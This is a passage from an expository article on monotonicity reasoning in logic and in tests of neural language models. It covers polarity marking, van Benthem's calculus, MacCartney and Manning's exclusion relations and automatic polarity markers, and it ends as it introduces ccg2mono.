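# Monotonicity Reasoning in Neural Language Models

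## What monotonicity reasoning is

Monotonicity reasoning is inference by replacing a word or phrase with a more general or more specific one. "Every dog barked" implies that every poodle barked, but "some dog barked" does not imply that some poodle barked, since the dog might have been a terrier. Both steps change only "dog" to "poodle", so the difference has to come from "every" and "some". With "some", the valid step replaces "dog" with a more general word, so if some dog barked, then some animal barked.

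*Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) recounts that logicians have known about inferences of this kind since Aristotle. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Johan van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez-Valencia built proof systems for them. Computational linguists now also use them to test neural language models. They are useful as tests because a rule determines the correct answer, and because a system that relies only on the similarity between "dog" and "poodle" will treat the "every" pair and the "some" pair alike.

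### The task and its labels

Researchers usually pose the test as natural language inference (NLI), in which a model labels the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) uses the three standard labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither holds. "Some dog barked" entails "some animal barked", contradicts "no dog barked", and is neutral towards "some poodle barked".

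Tests of monotonicity often use only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, count contradiction as non-entailment, because a contradicted hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. This loses little information, since a replacement in the wrong direction usually gives a neutral pair. For example, "A dog barked" neither entails nor contradicts "A poodle barked". Merging the labels also avoids an old problem with labelling contradictions. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, point out that a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same event. With two labels, the pair counts as non-entailment whether or not they do.

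Definitions of "follows" differ in strictness. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) adopts a common definition, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if people reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy" and raises the worry that a model could score well by reproducing errors that most people make. Monotonicity needs a strict definition. Yanaka and colleagues told their annotators to answer "entailment" only if the hypothesis is true in any situation the premise describes. A model trained on labels that use the looser definition has learned, to some extent, a different task from the one a strict test measures.

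### More general and more specific

A noun or verb phrase stands for the set of things it is true of. A is more specific than B, and B is more general than A, when A is a subset of B (written A ⊆ B), meaning that every member of A is also in B. For example, poodles are a subset of dogs, and dogs are a subset of animals. Linguists call "animal" a hypernym of "dog" and "poodle" a hyponym of "dog".

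Phrases stand in the same relation, and we can often recognize it from their structure without knowing what each word means. Adding a modifier usually narrows the set: young persons are a subset of persons, and whoever bought a movie ticket bought a ticket. In verb phrases, "and" narrows and "or" widens, so "sang and danced" is more specific than "sang", which is more specific than "sang or danced". There are exceptions to both patterns. A former senator is not a senator, and "and" between nouns often pools two sets instead of intersecting them ("the dogs and cats" includes more animals than "the dogs").

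Whole sentences are ordered too, by entailment. If one sentence entails another, it is the more specific of the two. The course notes *Monotonicity and reasoning with determiners*, from Leipzig University, treat both orders as instances of one Boolean order, which is the subset relation among sets and implication among truth values. We can then ask, for any context, whether replacing a phrase with a more general one makes the sentence more general, makes it more specific, or guarantees neither.

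Icard and Moss apply the same idea beyond sets of individuals. "Lives in" preserves the part-whole relation between places, so anyone who lives in Leipzig lives in Germany. "Lasts more than" reverses the order of durations, so a play that lasts more than six hours also lasts more than two.

### Upward, downward and non-monotone contexts

A determiner is a word or phrase such as "every", "some" or "exactly three" that combines with a noun. Semanticists treat it as a relation Q(A, B) between two sets, where A comes from the noun (its first argument) and B from the verb phrase (its second). In "every dog barked", A is the set of dogs and B the set of things that barked. For the second argument, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, give these definitions:

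- Q is upward monotone if, whenever Q(A, B) is true and B ⊆ B′, Q(A, B′) is true as well.
- Q is downward monotone if, whenever Q(A, B) is true and B′ ⊆ B, Q(A, B′) is true as well.

The definitions for the first argument are the same, except that A varies and B stays fixed. An upward monotone argument place is an upward entailing context, and a downward monotone one is a downward entailing context. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik illustrate this with "many" and "few". If many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work, many ride a bike to work. If few ride a bike to work, few ride a heavy bike to work.

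A context is non-monotone if it meets neither definition. For example, "exactly three dogs barked" doesn't imply "exactly three animals barked", because a seal may have barked too. Nor does it imply "exactly three poodles barked", because only one of the dogs may have been a poodle. Some replacements still preserve truth in such a context, as swapping a word for a synonym always does, but the context doesn't guarantee that a more general or more specific word will.

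| Determiner | True when | First argument | Second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | all of A lies inside B | downward | upward |
| some | A and B overlap | upward | upward |
| no | A and B do not overlap | downward | downward |
| most | more of A lies inside B than outside it | non-monotone | upward |
| exactly n | A and B share exactly n members | non-monotone | non-monotone |

Most rows follow from the second column. If all of A lies inside B, then so does any part of A, and A stays inside B when B grows. If two sets do not overlap, shrinking one of them cannot make them overlap.

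"Most" is upward in its second argument but neither upward nor downward in its first. "Most Seattleites like to go hiking" implies that most like to go outdoors (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026, *Cognitive Thermometers*), because enlarging B can add Seattleites to it but never remove any. For the first argument, suppose three of five students run, so "most students run" is true. If the two who don't run are the only linguistics students, "most linguistics students run" is false, so the argument is not downward. If we add ten teachers who don't run, "most students and teachers run" is false, so it is not upward either.

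Two entries in tables like this depend on a choice of reading. One is the first argument of "every". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005), Aristotle took "all A are B" to imply that there are some As, while modern logic does not. On Aristotle's reading, the inference from "every dog" to "every poodle" fails if there are no poodles. The other is "few", which Yanaka and colleagues list as downward in both arguments and Icard and Moss list as non-monotone in the first. Both classifications are defensible. If "few" means a small number, "few dogs bark" implies "few poodles bark". If it means a small proportion, five barking dogs out of a hundred are few, but those five may be the only poodles, in which case every poodle barks. Anyone building a test set has to choose a reading before labeling such a pair, and someone who gives the other answer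 isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

Determiners are only part of the story. A downward operator is any expression that makes at least one of its arguments downward entailing, and Yanaka and colleagues list negations, verbs, nouns, adverbs, prepositions and conditionals among them:

- "not": if Tom does not own a dog, he does not own a poodle.
- "without": what is true without a doubt is true without a reasonable doubt.
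- "rarely": someone who rarely listens to music rarely listens to opera.
- "deny": a minister who denies having taken gifts denies having taken expensive gifts.
- "if": "if a dog barks, the baby wakes" entails "if a poodle barks, the baby wakes".

"If" reverses only the clause it introduces. The other clause stays upward, so the same premise also entails that if a dog barks, someone wakes. In classical logic the "if" clause is downward, but everyday conditionals often have unstated exceptions. "If it is fine tomorrow, we'll go on a picnic" hardly commits the speaker to a picnic if it is fine and everyone has the flu. In ordinary speech, the downward inference therefore holds only when the more specific condition doesn't raise such an exception.

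The picnic example involves a different property with the same name. Logicians call an entire logic monotonic when added premises never cancel a conclusion. In the notation of *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), if a sentence φ follows from a set of sentences Γ, it also follows from Γ ∪ Δ, whatever sentences Δ contains. Much everyday reasoning lacks this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* describes someone who knows that most As are Bs, concludes that a certain A is a B, and retracts the conclusion on learning that this A is an exception. This kind of monotonicity concerns premises and conclusions, whereas the monotonicity of "every" concerns an argument place inside a sentence. A monotonic logic can therefore express sentences with non-monotone arguments. Classical first-order logic, for example, is monotonic and can express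 "exactly three dogs barked", in which both arguments are non-monotone. When AI researchers write "non-monotonic reasoning", they generally mean reasoning whose conclusions new information can overturn.

### The polarity of a position

Sentences often stack several operators, and then the table is not enough. Icard and Moss distinguish monotonicity from polarity. Monotonicity describes an operator's effect on each of its arguments. Polarity is the net direction (up, down or none) at a position in a whole sentence, after combining the effects of every operator above that position.

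In "every dog barked", "dog" has downward polarity because "every" is downward in its first argument. Adding "not" reverses the polarity again, which makes it upward. "Not every dog barked" means that at least one dog didn't bark. That dog is also an animal, so not every animal barked, and "dog" can be replaced with a more general word. The polarity of "barked" is reversed only once, by "not", because "every" is upward in its second argument. "Barked" therefore has downward polarity, and "not every dog barked" entails "not every dog barked loudly".

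Two reversals can also cancel when the words that cause them are not adjacent. In an example from Icard and Moss, "No aardvark without a keen sense of smell can find food" entails "No aardvark without a sense of smell can find food", because "sense of smell" is in the scope of both "without" and "no", whose effects cancel. Van Benthem's procedure computes the direction of entailment for every position in a sentence from its grammatical structure.

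A word's polarity is different from "sentence polarity", which is whether a sentence affirms or negates an event. "Not every dog barked" is a negated sentence, but the word "dog" in it has upward polarity.

Downward entailing contexts also affect grammar. Words such as "any" and "ever", which linguists call negative polarity items (NPIs), are acceptable mainly in these contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts "No one will ever succeed", which is acceptable, with "someone will ever succeed", which is not. Even the two arguments of one determiner can differ in this way. "Every student who has ever failed was there" is acceptable, but "every student has ever failed" is not. The match is imperfect, since "Only John ate any vegetables" is acceptable although it doesn't entail that only John ate kale (he may have eaten spinach). Still, NPIs in ordinary text provide some evidence about which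 contexts are downward entailing, even when the text contains no inferences.

### Training sets and models

Two large collections of sentence pairs supplied most of the training data for the neural models that researchers first tested on monotonicity. Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. They showed photo captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 online workers. For each caption, workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Williams and colleagues used much the same method to build the Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI), whose 433,000 pairs start with sentences from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls.

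Because the workers wrote freely, neither set contains many pairs that isolate a single replacement. Williams and colleagues report that the hypothesis differs from the premise by adding, substituting or shuffling one word in 1.6% of SNLI pairs and 1.2% of MultiNLI pairs. Deletions account for another 2.5% and 0.9%. The SNLI instructions give "there are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption to write for "two dogs are running through a field", which replaces "dogs" with the more general "animals", among other changes.

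The typical model of that period is Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained in two stages. In the first, they took text from books and Wikipedia, selected 15% of the word pieces, hid most of these, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. The model also had to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The second stage, fine-tuning, is further training on labelled examples of a particular task. For NLI, the model reads the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, a single added layer turns one of its internal vectors into a label, and training adjusts all the parameters. The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on MultiNLI, 4.6 points above the previous best. Specialised test sets were meant to check whether a score like that reflects any grasp of monotonicity.

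Large language models don't need this second stage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes three ways to give a model a task in a prompt: with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), or with as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). None of these changes the model's parameters. An NLI item then becomes a plain-language question about whether one sentence follows from another.

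*Lost in Inference* (2024) tested six language models on five NLI benchmarks and found that the benchmarks still separated better models from worse ones, though models of every size needed at least one worked example to reach reasonable accuracy. Even so, developers have mostly moved on to broader reasoning tests. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that results on specific NLI datasets have become scarce for current models.

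## How van Benthem's calculus derives polarity from grammar

In *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, van Benthem (2007) recalls that logic students in Amsterdam in the 1960s learned Augustus De Morgan's inference from "all horses are animals" to "all horse tails are animal tails" as proof that modern logic had superseded Aristotle's. Aristotle's syllogisms seem to deal only in simple predicates such as "horse", but the conclusion also involves a relation between a tail and its owner. First-order logic, the standard modern system, can express that relation using variables and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). With H for horses, A for animals, T for tails and R for "belongs to", the conclusion becomes ∀x((Tx ∧ ∃y(Hy ∧ Rxy)) → (Tx ∧ ∃y(Ay ∧ Rxy))).

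Van Benthem thinks this story gets the history wrong. Medieval logicians handled such inferences easily by treating them as replacements of one term with another. "Horse" has upward polarity in "tail of a horse", so replacing it with "animal" shows in one step, without variables, that a tail of a horse is a tail of an animal.

The hard part was telling whether a term in a complicated sentence could be replaced by a more general one or a more specific one. Sánchez Valencia (1991), in *Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar*, argues that William of Ockham had a precise criterion that was too complex to be practical, and that Leibniz and De Morgan had none. Charles Sanders Peirce later found a workable criterion for logical formulas. In its modern form, a predicate inside an even number of negations is in a positive position, where a more general predicate may replace it. Van Benthem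 and Sánchez Valencia extended this idea to ordinary sentences, using grammar to track where the direction of replacement reverses.

### Inference without translation

In *Essays in Logical Semantics* (1986), van Benthem outlined a "natural logic", a system of inference that works directly on grammatical form, without a separate level of logical formulas. It would include monotonicity among its components, along with conservativity, the principle that "every girl wept" is equivalent to "every girl is a girl who wept". Particular words would also contribute their own laws, such as the equivalence of "some A are B" and "some B are A". Van Benthem developed the marking of positions further in *Language in Action* (1991).

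In the same year, van Benthem's student Sánchez Valencia turned the outline into a proof system in his thesis. There, a grammatical derivation analyses the sentence, gives a recipe for computing its meaning, and is the object to which the rules of inference apply. An algorithm marks the positions in the derivation where replacement is safe. An earlier system by Patrick Suppes also worked on English phrase structure but had no marks, and it needed about 75 rules of inference, listed pattern by pattern. Sánchez Valencia points out that with marks these reduce to two, one for upward positions and one for downward positions.

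Sánchez Valencia's main objection to translating sentences into first-order logic, which already has a good proof system, is that the translation isn't systematic. "All men are perceptive" and "every man is perceptive" get the same formula. But when "not" is added before "perceptive" in both, some English speakers take the "all" sentence to mean that not all men are perceptive and the "every" sentence to mean that none are. A translator can't rely on grammar alone and has to work out what each sentence means before choosing a formula.

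The philosopher Richard Montague had by then found a systematic translation into a richer higher-order logic, but it had a different drawback. Montague wanted one treatment to cover odd cases such as "some prices are changing", which doesn't imply that some numbers are changing, even though every price is a number. Under that treatment, the valid inference from "some rodents hibernate" to "some animals hibernate" has the same form as the invalid one about prices, so its form alone can't justify it.

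Van Benthem describes monotonicity inference as both weaker and richer than first-order logic. It covers only some of the inferences that quantifiers support, but it doesn't depend on any particular formal system, and it applies to "most", which first-order logic cannot define.

W. V. Quine warned in 1960 that a logic for sentences "as they come" would need rules complicated in unilluminating ways. Sánchez Valencia concedes part of this. "Old men and women walk" entails "old women walk" if "old" modifies both nouns, but not if it modifies only "men", so the rules can't apply to a bare string of words, and his apply to parsed sentences instead. Van Benthem admitted in 2007 that he was "not entirely happy" with this, because a system that requires a parse begins to look like the modern formal logic it was supposed to avoid.

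### Words as functions

Van Benthem's calculus uses categorial grammar, which treats words as functions and builds phrases by applying a function to an argument. The grammar has two basic types, e for individuals and t for truth values. An intransitive verb such as "slept" takes an individual and returns a truth value, so its type is e → t. Common nouns also have this type, which Icard and Moss abbreviate as p, for "property".

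A determiner has type p → (p → t). It takes a noun and returns a function from verb phrases to truth values. "Every" applied to "lady" gives "every lady", of type p → t, and "every lady" applied to "weeps" gives a sentence.

Combining a transitive verb with an object such as "every book" requires one more rule. A transitive verb such as "read" takes two individuals, so its type is e → (e → t), or e → p. It can't apply to "every book", which isn't an individual, and "every book" can't apply to it, because "every book" takes a property. Van Benthem uses a rule from the philosopher Peter Geach, which lets an expression of type a → b also serve as (c → a) → (c → b). "Every book" has type p → t, so setting c to e gives it the additional type (e → p) → p. It can then take "read" as its argument and return the verb phrase "read every book".

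The calculus treats the object phrase as the function and the verb as its argument. Polarity requires something like this, because "no" in the object reverses the direction of inference for the verb in front of it. For example, if someone read no book, they also read no book carefully.

The calculus then marks each arrow with + if the function is upward monotone in that argument, − if it is downward monotone, and a dot if it is neither. "Every" is downward monotone in its noun and upward monotone in its verb phrase, so Icard and Moss write its type as p →⁻ (p →⁺ t). "No" has a minus on both arrows, and "most" has a dot on the first and a plus on the second.

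Other words get marks in the same way. "Blonde" intersects two sets, so a blonde friend is also a blonde acquaintance, and the arrow in the adjective's type carries a plus. "Best" gets a dot because, as van Benthem notes, "best friend" implies neither "best girlfriend" nor "best acquaintance". The relative pronoun "who" takes a verb phrase and then a noun and intersects them, so its type is p →⁺ (p →⁺ p).

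### Marking a whole sentence

The marking procedure starts at the root of the derivation, which is the whole sentence, and works towards the words. The procedure labels the root +. When a function applies to an argument, the function takes the label of the phrase they form, and the argument takes that label multiplied by the mark on the function's arrow. Multiplication follows the usual rule of signs (two minuses make a plus), and a dot times anything is a dot.

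Take "No student who read every book slept". Its structure is [no [student [who [read [every book]]]]] slept.

1. The whole sentence is +. The function is "no student who read every book" and the argument is "slept". The function stays +. "No" has a minus on its second arrow, so "slept" is −.
2. Inside the subject, "no" is the function and stays +. Its argument, "student who read every book", sits on the first arrow of "no", which also carries a minus, and becomes −.
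3. Inside that phrase, "who read every book" is the function and "student" the argument. The arrow carries a plus, so both are −.
4. Inside the relative clause, "who" is −, and so is its argument "read every book", because the arrow again carries a plus.
5. In "read every book", the function "every book" is −. Its argument "read" sits on the second arrow of "every", which is a plus, so "read" is − too.
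6. In "every book", the function "every" is −. Its argument "book" sits on the first arrow, a minus, and minus times minus makes "book" +.

So "student", "read" and "slept" have downward polarity and "book" has upward polarity. The same result comes from following each word's path to the root and counting the argument positions marked minus. An even count means upward polarity, and an odd count means downward. The path from "book" has two minuses, from "every" and "no", while the paths from the other three words have one each. A word with a dot anywhere on its path has no polarity.

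We can check two of the resulting inferences with sets. Let S be the students, L those who slept, and B those who read every book. The sentence is true if no one belongs to all three sets.

Suppose we replace "book" with the more general "publication". Anyone who read every publication read every book, so the set of people who read every publication is a subset of B. If no one in B is both a student and a sleeper, the same is true of any subset of B, so "No student who read every publication slept" follows. We can also replace "slept" with the more specific "slept soundly". The sound sleepers are a subset of L, so again no one can belong to all three sets.

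Replacing "book" with the narrower term "novel" is not a valid inference here. "No student who read every book slept" can be true while "no student who read every novel slept" is false, if a student who read every novel but skipped the dictionaries slept.

Determiners have polarity as well. In "No student who read every book slept", "every" is in a downward position. If there are any books, "every" is more specific than "some", because whoever read every book read some book. "No student who read some book slept" therefore entails the sentence with "every".

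The procedure needs only the structure above a word to find its polarity, so phrases off to the side can remain unanalysed. The computation can be organised in several ways. Van Eijck's *Natural Logic for Natural Language* treats the calculus as substitution at marked positions and proposes an improved marking algorithm. David Dowty explored grammars that give each word one type for upward positions and another for downward ones, so that a successful parse is enough to determine the polarity. Icard and Moss keep the marking separate because they also want to cover functions that are neither upward nor downward.

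### The replacement rule and why it is sound

Icard and Moss define an order ≤ on the meanings of each type so that they can state the rule once for all categories. For truth values, false ≤ true. Each individual is ≤ only itself. For functions, f ≤ g if f(a) ≤ g(a) for every argument a. For properties the order is the subset relation, and for sentences it is entailment.

They also order the types themselves. A function known to be upward is still a function, so a type with + or − on its arrow can stand in for the same type with a dot. More generally, σ →ᵐ τ can stand in for σ′ →ᵐ′ τ′ if σ′ can stand in for σ, τ can stand in for τ′, and the mark m′ is either the same as m or a dot. This makes it possible to compare "every" with "most", whose marks differ. Given "cat ≤ animal" and "every ≤ most", the calculus derives that if every animal runs, most cats run. (The second assumption is safe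 only if there are cats.)

The replacement rule applies when u ≤ v and u occurs in a larger expression t. Let t′ be t with v in place of u. Then t ≤ t′ if u has upward polarity in t, and t′ ≤ t if u has downward polarity. Three further rules let us write t ≤ t, chain two inequalities, and pass from f ≤ g to f(a) ≤ g(a).

The inference from "book" to "publication" shows why the rule is sound:

- book ≤ publication
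- every publication ≤ every book
- read every publication ≤ read every book
- student who read every publication ≤ student who read every book
- no student who read every book ≤ no student who read every publication
- no student who read every book slept ≤ no student who read every publication slept

Each line follows from the one before in one of two ways. If the phrase that changed is the function, the inequality is preserved because functions are ordered pointwise. If it is the argument, the inequality is preserved when the function is marked plus and reversed when it is marked minus. These are the two cases in the marking procedure, so the final label is plus if the number of reversals is even and minus if it is odd. The general result is proved by induction on the size of the expression. If a dot occurs on the way up, the inequality can't be carried any further and the rule doesn't apply.

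Soundness depends on the marks in the lexicon. If the lexicon marks "few" as downward in its first argument but a speaker uses it to mean a small proportion, the calculus can follow its rules correctly and still derive a conclusion that is false on that speaker's reading.

Icard and Moss also mention an alternative in which replacement applies only to a function's immediate argument and longer inferences build up line by line, as in the list above. The two versions prove the same things. Icard and Moss leave open which one is closer to how people reason, or more sensible for a computer.

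### What the completeness theorem covers

In *A Monotonicity Calculus and Its Completeness*, Icard, Moss and Tune (2017) prove soundness (the system derives only what follows) and completeness (it derives everything that follows) for a typed lambda calculus whose function arrows carry +, − or a dot. Besides constants and function application, this language has variables and a way to turn any expression with a gap into a function. Its statements are inequalities M ≤ N. They prove that M ≤ N can be derived from a set Γ of other inequalities if and only if M ≤ N holds in every structure in which all of Γ holds.

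The gaps are useful for stating assumptions. One assumption in the paper's example is that if all members of a category run, then few of them fly, which is an inequality between two sentences with a gap for the category. From this, "marsupial ≤ mammal", "soar ≤ fly" and the assumption that whoever deftly does something does it, we can prove that if all mammals run, few marsupials deftly soar.

"Every structure" is a broad class, which limits how much we can conclude about English from the theorem. For one thing, the structures treat "every" as an arbitrary constant, which must be downward in its first argument and upward in its second but need not mean *every*. The theorem therefore guarantees only what follows from the marks and the listed assumptions. Icard and Moss note that the 2014 system cannot derive "someone doesn't cry" from "not everyone cries", because it has no laws relating "not",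 "every" and "some". It also cannot derive "everyone who likes every clarinetist likes Pat" from "Pat is a clarinetist".

The other reason is that a function type in these structures may contain only some of the functions of that kind, as long as every expression of the language has a meaning. Semanticists usually intend full structures, which contain all of them, and the 2017 paper leaves open the question of completeness for full structures.

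Moss and Icard (2022), in *A Completeness Result for Inequational Reasoning in a Full Higher-Order Setting*, prove a completeness theorem for full structures, but for a smaller language. The language has no variables, and they observe that the natural rules would be incomplete for full structures if it had them. They also require any two elements of a basic type to have a common upper bound and a common lower bound. Sets of individuals meet this condition, since any two sets have a union and an intersection, but unordered individuals don't. The condition also creates new valid inferences. Suppose f is upward, g is downward, f ≤ g, and c is an upper bound of a and b. Then f(a) ≤ f(c) ≤ g(c) ≤ g(b), so f(a) ≤ g(b) even if a and b are unrelated. Moss and Icard add several rules to compensate for the restriction. They believe the original rules are complete without the restriction, but did not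 prove this.

Sánchez Valencia addressed a version of the worry about the gap between the two kinds of structure in his 1991 thesis. Some semanticists had argued that proof systems for natural language were hopeless because higher-order logic has no complete proof system. Sánchez Valencia replied that completeness is always relative to an interpretation, and that higher-order logic is complete if one allows the broader class of structures. The objection therefore works only if someone shows that those structures are wrong for natural language. This reply seems right, and soundness matters more for testing language models anyway, because it guarantees that the labels are correct.

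Every position marked + is upward. In their 2017 paper, Icard and colleagues also prove a converse for their lambda calculus. If replacing a variable in a fully simplified expression by something greater can never lower the expression's value in any structure, then every occurrence of the variable has the label +. This result is analogous to Roger Lyndon's 1959 theorem for first-order logic, which states that if a formula is upward in a predicate, some equivalent formula has that predicate only in positive positions.

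So the procedure misses nothing that the marks alone guarantee, but it can miss inferences that depend on what the words mean. "Exactly three dogs barked or more than three dogs barked" means that at least three dogs barked, so we can replace "dogs" with "animals" in both places. But "exactly three" has a dot on its arrow, so the procedure gives the first "dogs" no polarity.

### Where the calculus gives no answer

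A dot prevents everything below it from receiving a polarity. In "most students who own no dog slept", the word "no" would normally give "dog" a polarity, but "students who own no dog" is the first argument of "most", so "dog" has none. This is correct because neither "poodle" nor "animal" is a safe replacement, but the calculus provides no other information about such positions.

Many ordinary inferences combine several premises. The calculus can use an extra premise of the form "every A is B", because that amounts to A ≤ B. By adding conservativity, van Benthem also derives "all X are Y and Z" from "all X are Y" and "all X are Z". By conservativity, the first premise gives "all X are Y and X". The second premise amounts to X ≤ Z, and the last X is in an upward position, so Z can replace it.

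Other combinations require us to work out what a pronoun refers to. To conclude from "if Julia tries, she will succeed" and "Julia tries" that Julia will succeed, we have to know that "she" is Julia. Pronouns can also make a replacement invalid. From "everyone with a child owns a garden" and "every owner of a garden waters it", it doesn't follow that "everyone with a child waters it", because "it" now refers to the child. Van Benthem takes such cases to show that some inferences require information about the whole text.

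Scope ambiguity is a different kind of problem, because the calculus gives an answer, but the answer depends on the parse. Van Benthem's example is "No mortal man can slay every dragon". On the natural reading, no man can slay them all. "Dragon" is upward, so it follows that no mortal man can slay every animal. On the other reading, no man can slay any dragon. "Dragon" is downward, so we may replace it with "green dragon" but not with "animal". Only "every" and "dragon" change polarity between the readings. The other five words keep theirs, so a reasoner could draw many conclusions from the sentence without deciding which reading is meant. Sánchez Valencia proposes the term "strong entailment" for conclusions that hold on every parse.

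Some words, such as "many", have no fixed marks. Van Benthem cites the Mohists, Chinese logicians of the fifth century BC, who observed that robbers are people but that abounding in robbers is not abounding in people. Fifty robbers in a town are many, but fifty inhabitants are not. If "many" means "more than N" for some fixed N, it is upward in both arguments. If the standard varies with the noun or verb phrase, as van Benthem thinks more likely, it is upward in neither. "Many people ride a heavy bike to work" then implies "many people ride a bike to work" only if the same number counts as "many" in both sentences.

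Context can interfere with an inference even when the subset relation holds. Those who verbally attacked the president did, strictly speaking, attack the president, but "they attacked the president" suggests physical violence. A test set that includes such a pair partly measures how a reader handles such suggestions.

The last gap is exclusion. "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is not a cat" because no dog is a cat. But the calculus uses only the relation ≤, which doesn't hold between dogs and cats because neither set contains the other.

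### Adding exclusion: seven relations

Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning, computer scientists at Stanford, extended the approach to exclusion in 2009. Where the original calculus tracks inclusion, their system tracks seven relations. Icard and Moss define them for any domain with suitable "and" and "or" operations, which covers sets, sentences and determiners. For two sets X and Y within a domain, they come to this:

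| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | X and Y have the same members | couch, sofa |
| inclusion | X is a subset of Y | dog, animal |
| reverse inclusion | Y is a subset of X | animal, dog |
| negation | X and Y don't overlap and together cover the domain | animate, inanimate |
| exclusion | X and Y don't overlap | dog, cat |
| cover | X and Y together cover the domain | animal, non-dog |
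| independence | nothing guaranteed | dog, hungry |

The system turns the premise into the hypothesis through a chain of small edits. For each edit, it looks up the relation between the old and new word, then works out the resulting relation between the sentences before and after the edit (projection). Finally, it combines these sentence relations along the chain (joining).

Take the premise "every stray is a dog" and the hypothesis "not every stray is a cat".

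The first edit changes "dog" to "cat", and the relation between those words is exclusion. Knowing that "every" is upward in its second argument isn't enough to project this relation. We also need the fact that "every" distributes over "and" there: every stray is both a dog and a cat exactly if every stray is a dog and every stray is a cat. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, so if there are any strays, "every stray is a dog" and "every stray is a cat" can't both be true. The relation between the two sentences is therefore exclusion too.

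The second edit changes "every" to "not every". This is negation because exactly one of "every stray is a cat" and "not every stray is a cat" is true.

Joining the two relations gives inclusion, which between sentences is entailment. The premise excludes the middle sentence, so the middle sentence is false whenever the premise is true. The hypothesis is true whenever the middle sentence is false, so it is also true whenever the premise is.

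The first step would have failed with "some", which is upward in its second argument, like "every", but distributes over "or" and not over "and". "Some stray is a dog" and "some stray is a cat" can both be true, so exclusion between "dog" and "cat" projects to independence between the sentences. Three marks are therefore no longer enough, and the version of the system that Icard and Moss describe has nine. These separate upward functions that distribute over "and", over "or", over both or over neither, and they make matching distinctions among downward functions. For instance, "no" turns "or" into "and", since no aardvark eats kelp or carrots exactly if no aardvark eats kelp and no aardvark eats carrots.

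Joining often loses information. "Every stray is a dog" also entails the stronger sentence "no stray is a cat", again if there are strays. The obvious chain changes "dog" to "cat" and then "every" to "no". Each edit produces a sentence that excludes the one before it. But two sentences that both exclude a third can be related in several ways, so joining exclusion with exclusion gives independence. Reversing the order of the edits doesn't help, because "no" projects the exclusion between "dog" and "cat" to independence. The system misses the entailment by either route.

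## Programs that mark polarity in ordinary sentences

Van Benthem's procedure starts from a grammatical derivation in which every arrow already has its mark. A program that processes news text is given only a string of words, so it needs a parser that returns a structure for any sentence. It also needs a lexicon that lists each operator and the direction of each of its arguments. Wide-coverage grammars combine words in other ways besides applying a function to an argument, so the program needs marking rules for those combinations too.

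MacCartney and Manning (2007), in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, introduced NatLog, the first system to apply the calculus to this kind of text.

### NatLog: patterns over phrase-structure trees

NatLog uses the Stanford parser, which was trained on hand-parsed sentences to group words into noun phrases, prepositional phrases and clauses. These groups don't always match the order in which functions apply to arguments, so MacCartney and Manning had to change Sánchez Valencia's marking algorithm substantially. They wrote a list of downward and non-monotone operators, each with search patterns for the parse tree. For "without", one pattern finds the word and another finds the prepositional phrase around it, which the program marks as downward. For "most", the patterns find a noun phrase, which gets no polarity, and a clause, which is marked upward. Where the spans of two operators overlap,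 the program combines their directions in the usual way.

A year later, *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2008) extended the list to verbs such as "refuse". In its example, "Jimmy Dean refused to move without blue jeans", "refused" reverses the polarity of everything after it, so "move" is downward. "Without" reverses the polarity of "blue jeans" a second time, so "blue jeans" is upward. The sentence therefore entails "Jimmy Dean refused to dance without pants", because "dance" is more specific than "move" and "pants" is more general than "blue jeans".

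MacCartney and Manning call the patterns "imperfect but effective". They tested the full system on FraCaS, a collection of textbook-style inference problems. On its 44 single-premise problems about quantifiers, accuracy rose from 84% in 2007 to 98% in 2008. But they had concentrated on such problems during development, and people had corrected the word alignments for the 2008 run, so the scores are better evidence of how well the logic works than of how the system would perform on new text.

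A later version of the marker, part of Stanford's CoreNLP library, works on dependency parses, which link individual words instead of grouping them. According to Stanford NLP's documentation, it labels each operator with its identity and the extent of its arguments. Hu and Moss list its typical errors in *An Automatic Monotonicity Annotation Tool Based on CCG Trees*. The marker gives "most" and "many" no polarity in either argument, although "most" is upward in its second argument. It treats "the" like "some", misses the reversal in "if" clauses and after "refuse", and sometimes marks the subject of "doesn't" as downward, as if the negation covered it.

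Stacked negations also cause errors. *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (Chen and Gao, 2021) tests the sentence "No newspapers did not report no bad news". "Report", "bad" and "news" are each inside three reversals and should be marked downward, but NatLog marks all three upward.

### ccg2mono: categorial grammar with more ways to combine

Hu and Moss (2018), in *Polarity Computations in Flexible Categorial Grammar*, stayed closer to van Benthem's approach. Their program, ccg2mono, takes parses in combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which is related to van Benthem's grammar but has extra rules for combining phrases. These include type raising, which turns an argument into a function, and composition, which joins two functions into one. Hu and Moss worked out how marks and polarities pass through both.

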